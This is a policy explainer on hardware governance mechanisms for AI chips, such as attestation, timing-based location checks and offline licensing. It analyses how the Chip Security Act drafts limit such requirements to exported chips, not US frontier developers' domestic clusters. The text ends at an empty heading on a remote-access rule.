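# Whether governance mechanisms in AI chips would bind US frontier developers or only exported chips

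## The chip mechanisms and the export rules behind them

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in an AI chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or the server around it that help an outside party check or enforce a rule about where the chip is or what it does. Some already ship in commercial products, while others are only proposals. A government that makes such a feature compulsory must also decide whose chips the rule covers. The engineering is much the same whether the government requires the feature only in exported chips or in every large installation, including those where US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their own models.

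An AI chip is a processor that carries out many multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Nvidia's recent generations are Hopper (the H100), Blackwell (the B200) and Vera Rubin.

No single chip can train a frontier model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak speed, so one chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days at peak speed, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Developers therefore wire chips together into clusters. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview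 with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), equates 450,000 advanced chips with one to two cutting-edge AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Machines on that scale need conspicuous buildings and a lot of power, which is one reason regulators look to hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms still need engineering work but no fundamental research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are technically plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear route to a product. The table applies the scale to the five kinds of mechanism that matter most to the argument over scope.

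| Mechanism | What it measures or blocks | Who holds the keys | Readiness, per Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Proves which chip is replying and what firmware it runs | The chip holds a secret key from the factory; the manufacturer vouches for it | Near-term on commercial features; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| Location verification | Sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from known servers | The chip holds the key; a regulator, chip designer or third party runs the servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
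| Offline licensing | Stops or slows a chip whose licence has run out | The licence issuer: a company, a regulator or several governments together | Requires R&D |
| Remote reduction of performance | Slows or disables a chip already in use | Whoever can withhold the next authorisation | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Workload verification | Shows what kind of computation took place, or how much | Nobody, where a cloud company reads its own records; otherwise the chip and a trusted verifier | From currently deployable in cooperative clouds to requires R&D for on-chip metering |

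### Attestation

Attestation relies on a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip and a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures made with the private key. When a checking service sends a request, the chip signs a report on its identity and firmware, and the service compares the report with a record of what an untampered chip should show. No one can forge a valid signature without the private key. A related feature, secure boot, at startup blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature.

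Nvidia designed these features for clouds in which many customers share machines and the cloud company guards the building. They are therefore less suited to stopping a smuggler or a hostile government, which may have physical possession of the chip. Ansari, citing the research organisation RAND, notes that the H100's protections do not cover physical attacks on the GPU's own operation.

Support for attestation varies by Nvidia product as well as by chip generation. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure for a single chip is the same on Hopper and Blackwell. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin but offers attestation only on the latter two. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, can therefore sign a report about itself, but its owner cannot get that check through Fleet Intelligence.

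Frontier training adds a further difficulty because thousands of chips work on one job. Ansari says the protected mode of current GPUs, which prevents even the machine's owner from reading the data, cannot handle work spread over several GPUs. Intel, which runs its own attestation service, now lists multi-GPU attestation for the H100, so the limit has loosened, at least for signed reports. But a set of signed reports from the chips in a server is still far from proof about a single computation across a whole cluster.

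### Location verification

GPS works poorly in data centres because satellite signals often fail to get through the walls and an adversary can fake them (Mulligan 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found timing to be the most promising approach. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

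Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each leg, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip may well be much nearer than 1,000 kilometres, since cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A cautious regulator would also allow for someone cheating with a radio link, on which signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. That would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.

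When several landmark servers surround a site, each reply defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. A smuggler gains little by delaying replies, because delay can only enlarge the circles. Mulligan points out that a chip whose possible locations span the globe would itself look suspicious.

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a CSET estimate, taken from another news outlet, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours the checks, uses a figure of about 50 miles. A signal takes only a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles through fibre and back, so even a slight delay in a network switch makes the result less precise. Either level of accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish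 Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour. Timing also doesn't show who is using the chip, which matters when a company rents it out over the internet.

The weakest point is the key, because someone who extracts it from a smuggled chip could load it into another device at the approved address, and that device would respond on time. James Petrie, a compute security specialist whom Mulligan interviewed, thinks extraction would be difficult because the key is on the chip itself and removing it takes highly specialised tools. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose avoiding stored keys and recognising each GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

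A correct location reading is of little use unless someone knows where the chip should be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) would make one body responsible for each chip's intended location, even after the chip has changed hands several times, and would have a government-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's researchers judged location methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only timing and physical inspection currently pass. Tavenner reports that in their simulations of more than ten million scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The researchers would reserve inspectors for following up leads.

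Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. Ansari repeats an estimate of under $1 million to set up and maintain a few dozen servers for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Investigating leads would add to the cost of the servers. CSET calls the cost of deployment feasible but non-trivial.

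Researchers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s, using Google's cloud servers as reference points. Fleet Intelligence, a commercial tool, lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require the tool for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

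### Offline licensing and remote reduction of performance

Attestation and timing checks produce information, but a chip that fails them keeps working. Offline licensing makes a chip's operation depend on a license that expires.

In Petrie's design, which Ansari describes in detail, the chip carries a public key in its permanent circuitry and keeps a running allowance of computation. To renew the allowance, the chip generates a random number and the licence issuer signs a licence that matches it. The chip checks the signature and resumes or continues work. Because the number is new each time, an old licence cannot be reused. The exchange doesn't need a live connection. A technician could carry the licence on a memory stick, so the design also suits data centres with no link to the outside world. Once the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops functioning. A gentler version from RAND would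 cut the GPU to 1 per cent of normal performance.

Petrie would build the check into thousands of security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker could not defeat it by disabling one component. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small can resist attack. An attacker can disturb a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a licence, or infer secrets from its power consumption, and experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting against such attacks takes extra space. Ansari therefore asks only that cheating should cost companies and smugglers more than complying, and that a state that tampers with its own chips should leave traces an inspector can find.

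Whoever holds the signing key decides whether the chip runs. A single manufacturer or regulator could hold it, or the chip could require signatures from a majority of a chosen group of governments. Companies can already sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence, as Intel On Demand does with processor features, but nobody has yet built such licensing into an AI chip with the security a government would need. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, so a programme that began today would take five and a half to eight years to have an effect.

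Remote performance reduction uses a similar mechanism on a particular chip after its sale. If a regulator learns that a chip has reached a forbidden country, it withholds the next authorisation and the chip slows down or stops. Region locking does the same automatically whenever the chip cannot prove its location. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told Mulligan that Nvidia could add timing checks for location with a fairly simple firmware update, but secure geofencing, according to Mulligan, may need more extensive changes to the chips. Nvidia has said its chips contain no kill switches. Ansari expects the main resistance to be political, because many states would refuse to depend on hardware that a foreign authority could turn off.

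### Workload verification

A chip in an approved location with a valid licence could be used either to train a prohibited model or to forecast the weather. Workload verification tries to distinguish between such uses, and rules on training would depend on it.

The easiest version uses signals that a data centre already collects, such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips are. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on these signals have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Ansari rates the method as deployable where the cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work.

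Counting the operations would give a firmer answer. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory access and data traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are poor evidence if the owner has a motive to cheat. One alternative is a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would have to pass through this processor. Its designers are confident that some variant will work but acknowledge that early ones may compromise on security. How much the processor would slow the AI chip is still unknown.

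A third family of methods checks the training itself. At regular intervals, the developer saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Firmware on the chip records each snapshot's hash, a short code that changes if the snapshot does. An inspector then picks a stretch of training between two snapshots, repeats the computation and checks whether the results match. This could reveal a false account of a declared training run without exposing the weights to the inspector, if both sides trust the cluster that repeats the computation. Ansari places this method among the mechanisms that require R&D.

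All of these methods are harder to apply when a developer splits up the work. BLOOM, a language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and a RAND analysis showed that its developers could in theory have presented the job as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Providers that do not share records would have trouble noticing. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep pace with the frontier.

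### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It sorts these goods into numbered classes, with AI chips above certain performance thresholds in 3A090 and computers that contain them in 4A090. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies the same two classes as the target of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require security mechanisms in exported chips. Sending controlled chips to a restricted destination requires an export licence, which is a government permit for a transaction and has no technical connection with the signed licence in an offline licensing scheme.

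US law distinguishes three kinds of movement. If a supplier in California ships a server to a company in Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian company sends the server on to China, that is a reexport, and US rules can still apply. If the company instead sells the server to another Malaysian firm, that is an in-country transfer, because the server has a new user but stays in Malaysia.

Most enforcement problems arise after the first sale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and most AI chips sold abroad never enter the United States, because US companies design them but factories elsewhere make them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company, which imports GPUs legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.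 BIS looks for such cases with trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and checks at foreign sites. Location verification would give it another source of leads.

Each of the three terms involves a foreign country. The Chip Security Act uses the same terms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". A US developer that buys chips and runs them in Texas does none of these things. A landmark server could time those chips as easily as chips in Malaysia, but a rule written in these terms would not authorize BIS to require it.

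## What it means for a mechanism to bind a developer

Suppose the law did let BIS time the chips in Texas. That alone would say little about what the company running them could or could not do. Asking whether a chip mechanism "applies domestically" runs together five questions:

- Is the feature physically present in the chip?
- Is it on?
- Does a law or a contract require the owner to use it?
- Who controls it: the owner, the manufacturer or a government?
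- Does it limit what a developer may train or deploy, or only show something, such as where the chip is?

A mechanism binds a developer when it takes away a choice the developer would otherwise have, such as starting a training run above a certain size. A feature can work in every chip a company owns without removing any such choice. The table shows how some real cases and one proposal differ in this respect.

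| Case | In the chip? | On? | Compulsory? | Who controls it? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tracking of its own chips | Method not public | Yes | No | Google | Nothing |
| Fleet Intelligence at a US neocloud | Partly: a key in the chip, the rest in software | If the owner installs it | No | The owner and Nvidia | Nothing |
| Fleet Intelligence at a neocloud elsewhere | The same | Yes, under Nvidia's new policy | Yes, at Nvidia's insistence | The owner and Nvidia | Nothing directly |
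| Nvidia's H800 and H20 | Yes | Always | No duty on the buyer | Nobody after the sale | Speed |
| Operation counters in the H100 | Yes | Available for debugging | No | Whoever controls the firmware | Nothing |
| Operating licence for large training runs | Not yet | Not yet | Only if a law or treaty says so | The licence issuer | Size or type of training run |

### Tracking that the owner controls

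Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security purposes, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The report is based on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, and Google did not respond to a request for comment. The report doesn't explain the tracking method, which could rely on the chips themselves or on other systems in the data centre.

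If the report is right, Google, a US frontier developer, already runs location checks on its own fleet of chips. That is evidence that such checks are practical at scale, but they put Google under no obligation to anyone. Google decides which chips to track, who sees the results and when to stop. The checks also don't limit which models Google can train on those chips.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool will soon be optional for some customers and compulsory for others. Nvidia offers it free to any owner of its data-centre GPUs, and Lambda, a US neocloud, was an early user. Under the policy of November 2026, a neocloud in Malaysia will have to use the tool, while Lambda can still drop it. The two companies may have identical chips and software. Their obligations differ because of Nvidia's own requirement, which it could extend to US customers or abandon without any change in the law.

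The owner installs the tool's program on each server, Nvidia runs the checking service, and BIS can ask for the results in an audit. None of them can use the tool to stop a chip because, according to Nvidia, the program cannot modify the GPU's configuration or operation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia could not switch off its GPUs even if it found them in China, though the data might help it work out how they got there.

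### Limits built into chips for China

By contrast, Nvidia's reduced-performance chips for China limited what buyers could do but tracked nothing. The US export rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing performance with links to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The H100's links run at 900, so Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed at the arithmetic used in AI training but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links matter because the chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results.

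BIS rewrote the thresholds in October 2023 to cover the H800, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The H20 has fast links to other chips, but it performs about 148 trillion operations per second, compared with roughly 990 trillion for the H100 at the same precision. At peak speed, ten thousand H20s would need about 78 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, while the same number of H100s would need about 12.

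These limits worked without a key, a server or the buyer's cooperation. They were permanent, and they slowed a weather forecast as much as a language model. Neither product affected US developers, who went on buying the H100. Even for Chinese buyers, a slower chip made a training run longer or more expensive but did not cap its size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software it had designed for the slower links.

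A limit fixed at the factory also cannot change when policy does. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, although the chip itself had not changed. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Early in 2026 the government allowed sales of the H200 to approved customers in China, though Newsday reported that the approval did not cover the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200 is a full-speed product with no reduction for the Chinese market, so the export licence restricts its buyers and the hardware does not.

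### Dormant features, keys and legal authority

Some of the parts for a stricter mechanism are already in US data centres. A RAND analysis summarised by Ansari suggests adding logic to the H100's operation counters to enforce a maximum set by a licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that operating licences might be added to current chips through firmware updates and secure boot. According to the same paper, these would be very unlikely to withstand attempts by a state to bypass them, although security cameras and other ways to detect tampering might help where inspectors have physical access.

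A dormant feature of this kind does not bind anyone until someone holds both the key that operates it and the legal authority to use it. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, but that gives it no general right to ration a customer's computation. A government that had the authority but not the key could fine a developer or order Nvidia to act, but it could not stop the chips itself.

The government can regulate developers without relying on any chip feature. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computation. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips running at peak speed. The order covered US companies, but its reporting rules relied on the companies' own figures and did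 not limit the size of a training run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Under an operating licence, the body with authority over a developer would also control the key to its chips. Petrie and colleagues' *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a cryptographic licence for particular actions, such as a very large training run. An authority would grant the licence to a developer that had passed an audit, and could refuse to renew it after a violation. In a stricter version, the authority would have to approve each run of certain types. Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licensing that would let a central authority approve or deny further computation, depending on current risk, legal status and compliance with safety protocols.

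Either design would bind the developer of a US cluster in the full sense, since refusing a licence would stop the run. It would also give the issuer considerable power over individual companies. Petrie and colleagues contrast licences with a general ruleset built into every device, which makes it harder for whoever sets the rules to single out one company. But a ruleset can respond only to what the device can detect. If a developer lied to an auditor, the chip could not detect it, so a licence that someone could withhold would be more useful.

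If several parties shared control of the licences, any one of them might be able to block a run. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens such control to distributing a veto.

### What location checks would do in a US cluster

Suppose Congress extended location verification to every large cluster in the United States, and 100,000 H100s in Texas responded on time every day. The regulator would know roughly where the chips were. Their owner could then start a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take about twelve days at peak speed. The chips would pass every check during the run and when the developer later put the model on sale, whether or not the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities.

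Supporters of the Chip Security Act offer this property as reassurance. The CAIS Action Fund says the bill verifies "where chips are, not what they compute", and quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring kill switches or geofencing. This is a fair answer to fears of spyware, but it also means that extending the same checks to US developers would not constrain their training decisions.

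Adding an off switch would not necessarily change that. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules both to track exported chips and to stop them from booting without proper authorisation under export controls. The boot restriction would be harder to build than tracking, and it would limit smugglers. But a US developer's chips are normally where they should be, and a lock that allowed a chip to run only in Texas would not restrict what the developer ran on it there.

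Location checks on US chips could still help find stolen or missing chips, a use IAPS mentions both at home and abroad, and could expose buyers who acquire chips in the United States and quietly ship them overseas. But to limit a dangerous training run in the United States, a regulator would need a rule about training, evidence of what the cluster was computing and some way to stop or punish a violation. A chip mechanism would have to cover US clusters to help enforce such a rule, but coverage alone wouldn't be enough, because the mechanism might report only where the chips are.

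### Whether a register has to come first

A good reply is that nobody can enforce a limit on a cluster they don't know about. A developer could declare one data centre, accept every inspection there and train the prohibited model somewhere else. On this view, any later limit first requires a reliable register of chips, and location verification is worth extending to US chips because it would help build that register.

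Small gaps in such a register could matter a great deal. Suppose a country has two million chips as fast as the H100 and its register misses 5 per cent of them. In a single cluster, those 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at peak speed. Belfield therefore treats location verification as an aid to an audited register. IAPS goes further and suggests that regulators could use location verification to detect large concentrations of chips, which might indicate training, and to roughly estimate the model's size.

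The reply is right about the order of work, but it is less persuasive as a case for location checks in particular, because much of a US register could come from other records. Cloud companies already log the type of chip, the hours used and the network layout for billing and other business purposes. Ansari rates these records as deployable now, but they don't cover computation on a company's own premises, and some frontier developers own their data centres. Timing checks could help fill that gap with evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Such evidence is scarce. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures for training compute.

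The evidence would still provide only part of the information needed for the register. Timing is too coarse to show whether 100,000 chips form one cluster or ten separate ones. A concentration of chips would give an inspector a reason to visit, and the inspector would have to establish the rest on site.

Even a complete register needs someone who can act on it. IAPS draws a comparison with mobile phones, each of which has a unique identification number. When a phone tries to join a network, the network checks its number against a list of stolen phones. The list is effective because the network can refuse service to any phone on it. The nearest equivalent for AI chips would be an operating licence that is renewed only if the chip reports its location or activity, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers. Location data could then help limit training,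 provided the licence also had terms about training.

The records that researchers have proposed for export enforcement would be a poor starting point for a register of US clusters. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS require notice of exports, reexports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips, so that it can better track chips outside the United States. CSET's proposed central record of intended locations is also meant to help enforce export controls. If either covered only chips that had gone abroad, it would omit the chips that US developers bought and ran at home, which a limit on US training would have to cover.

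## Which chips US rules and bills cover

The Chip Security Act has come closer to becoming law than any other US measure on chip mechanisms. It is part of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026. As of 9 December, the House had yet to vote on the bill, which would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Congress was on track to pass the chip measures within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

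### How the bill reached the defence package

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports.

Supporters' arguments for the bill have been almost entirely about chips that leave the country. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if the United States is going to export advanced AI chips, it needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, pointed to a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

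*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July 2026 that the Senate's defence bill might include the Chip Security Act and two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Neither deals with the chips that US companies run in the United States.

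In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. The Business Times attributes the different outcome this time to bipartisan criticism of Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom lawmakers questioned in early December about chips diverted to China.

### The words that decide which chips count

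Huizenga's bill has changed considerably since May 2025. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the original. Of three later versions, the first is a discussion draft of August 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The second is the committee's text of March 2026, and Rehman quotes its main provisions. The third is Huizenga's proposed addition to the defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

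| Version | Trigger | Deadline for the first requirements | What the mechanism must show | Later, stronger requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Before a chip is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or in a foreign country" | 180 days | Where the chip is | Compulsory if Commerce finds suitable ones; before export |
| August 2025, discussion draft | Before a chip is "exported or reexported to a foreign country" or "in-country transferred in a foreign country" | One year | Where the chip is | Compulsory if Commerce finds suitable ones; no mention of export |
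| March 2026, committee text | "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country" | One year | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Optional; at the time of export |
| June 2026, proposed addition to the defence bill | "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred to or within a foreign country" | One year | The same, as far as this fits Commerce's own recommendations | Optional; at the time of export |

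*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the December provision as new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. Negotiators may have changed Huizenga's wording between June and December, so the June text is only a guide to the provision's exact terms.

The main requirement covers a chip when someone sends it to a foreign country or transfers it within one, regardless of the owner's nationality, the size of the cluster or the kind of model the owner trains. This basic trigger hardly changed in 13 months.

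Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so a cluster in Texas also contains chips that have crossed a border. A direct shipment from Taiwan to Texas does not go to a foreign country. But if a chip stops at a server plant in Mexico on the way, the leg to Mexico could count as a reexport, and the requirement, read literally, might apply to it.

The June text largely settles what happens once such a chip arrives. Under one of its rules of construction, which limit how a law can be read, nothing in the section directs the Secretary of Commerce to apply its requirements to "any covered integrated circuit products in the United States". The August 2025 draft had no such clause. A US developer could cite the clause against any attempt to apply the section to chips in the United States, though it does not forbid domestic regulation under another law.

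The June text covers chips and computers in the two export classes for AI hardware, 3A090 and 4A090, plus some related classes and "functionally equivalent" products. It excludes ordinary central processors, most network switches, and products not designed or marketed for data centres. The requirement could therefore apply to rival AI chips with similar functions as well as Nvidia's.

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the drafters also narrowed what the mechanism must show. Suppose an export licence named a data centre in Norway and the chips turned up in Sweden. Under the May 2025 text, a licence holder with credible information about the move would have had to report it promptly to Commerce. The June text instead requires a mechanism that can show whether chips have gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce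 adds. An unexplained move to Sweden might still breach the licence, but the mechanism would not have to detect it.

The timing of the duty is less clear. The May 2025 text required the feature to be in the chip before export. The March and June versions apply to a chip that "is exported" and allow checks that can only happen after it arrives. They do not clearly cover chips already abroad when the rule took effect. The requirement would apply to those chips if their owner later resold them to another foreign company, because the sale would be an in-country transfer or a reexport.

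### Complying without a feature in the chip

The name of the Act suggests a feature in the silicon, but a company might comply with the bill by sending people to count servers. In the original bill, a chip security mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, as long as it provided location verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a working draft from July 2025, added examples that have stayed in the bill since:

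- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a suitable company that it can account for all its chips;
- timed signals, or pings, between the chip and a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that Commerce considers good enough.

The June version of the bill uses the word "attestations" for the company statements. These are promises by a company and are unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce. In November 2026, while Congress was still negotiating, MIT Technology Review described the draft as accepting inspections, company attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

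Commerce would decide which of these methods to require. Under the June text, it could vary the requirements by region and party, based on the risk of diversion and US foreign policy interests. For example, a data centre in Norway might need an annual inventory, while one in Malaysia might have to answer pings every day. The section also can't be read to require location features that need physical changes to hardware, so the first requirements would have to work on existing chip designs.

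A company's nationality does not affect the trigger, but it does affect whether the company can rely on its own statements. The 2025 drafts allowed statements only from companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June text adds any "entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable". To rely on its own statements, a US company must satisfy Commerce that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A US developer that runs its own data centre abroad could probably meet that test more easily than one that rents space from a local company.

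Rehman objects that audits in the March text only have to be periodic. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment in advance, which is why nuclear inspectors use surprise visits as well as scheduled ones. The June text has the same wording on audits, so the objection applies to it too. The bill would let Commerce require random visits in its regulations, but a company that preferred fixed dates could cite the word "periodic" to oppose them.

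The June text would also allow Commerce to waive any requirement if it places an undue burden on US competitiveness and is inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips that escape the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Workload verification and the second stage

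The bill has always had a second stage, in which Commerce would study stronger mechanisms and perhaps add them. In the May 2025 text, only this stage might have covered what a developer computes. It would have given Commerce a year to assess the feasibility, cost and security of several methods, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Such changes could in principle slow a smuggled chip or switch it off.

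If Commerce judged any of the mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within two years of finishing the assessment. The acceptable purposes went beyond preventing smuggling to include "any national security or foreign policy objective" that Commerce thought appropriate, wording it might have used to justify checks on large training runs. But Commerce could have required the mechanisms only before export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. Workload verification could therefore have been mandatory for a US developer's chips in Norway but not for the same model of chip in Texas.

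The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that a chip security mechanism could let attackers disrupt or disable chips, including chips in the United States. By August 2025 the bill's drafters had removed workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips from the list of methods to study. They had also added a rule of construction about mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, with kill switches and geofencing as examples.

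Neither method reappears in the June 2026 text. Commerce must still assess ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" it considers appropriate against unauthorised use, access or exploitation. Commerce could study workload verification under that catch-all, but it would have to supply its own reason for doing so. The listed purposes are export compliance, the detection of diversion and of smuggling intermediaries, US technology leadership, orderly implementation and industry feedback, and they no longer include general national security objectives.

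The bill's rule on kill switches is weaker than some of the bill's defenders suggest. The Center for AI Safety has described the bill as explicitly forbidding them, but under the June text, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require one. That wording does not clearly prevent Commerce from requiring one under a different power, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement authority. Still, a second-stage rule that disabled chips would fit poorly with the bill's stated intent, and a court might well reject it.

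Export remained the trigger for the second stage in the original bill and in the March and June versions. The August 2025 draft would instead have required "any covered integrated circuit product" to incorporate the improvements, without mentioning export in that sentence. Read alone, the sentence would cover chips that stayed in the United States. The omission was probably loose drafting, because the improvements were to build on mechanisms that only exported chips needed, and the draft still contained bracketed drafting questions. The later versions restored the reference to export.

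They also made the second stage optional and slower. If the June text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a first report in mid-2027 and issue a final rule on the initial mechanisms by the end of that year. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would follow by the end of 2028. Commerce "may" then require them within another two years, so even if it chose to, it might not do so until the end of 2030.

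### Commerce's record of chips

The bill also comes close to creating the register of chips that a limit on training would need. The May 2025 and June 2026 versions would both let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each. A chip is covered because of its export class, which is the same whether the chip is in Texas or Kuala Lumpur. The sentence authorising the record does not by itself limit it to chips abroad, though Commerce would need information about domestic chips to include them.

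Commerce's powers to collect the information depend on exports. It may verify the ownership and location of chips after their export, reexport or transfer in a foreign country. Under the May 2025 text, it may demand information for the record from holders of export licences and other authorisations. The June text widens this group to people who design, make, sell, guard or distribute chips, but only for products on their way to a foreign country. Nvidia might have to report the buyer of a server bound for Paris, but the provision would not require this for an identical server bound for Dallas.

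Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking compliance with a future treaty. If that treaty covered both US and foreign clusters, the record would be at most half of what was needed. It could still be useful for that half, particularly in countries that lack inspectors or have no record of their own.

### The remote-access rule

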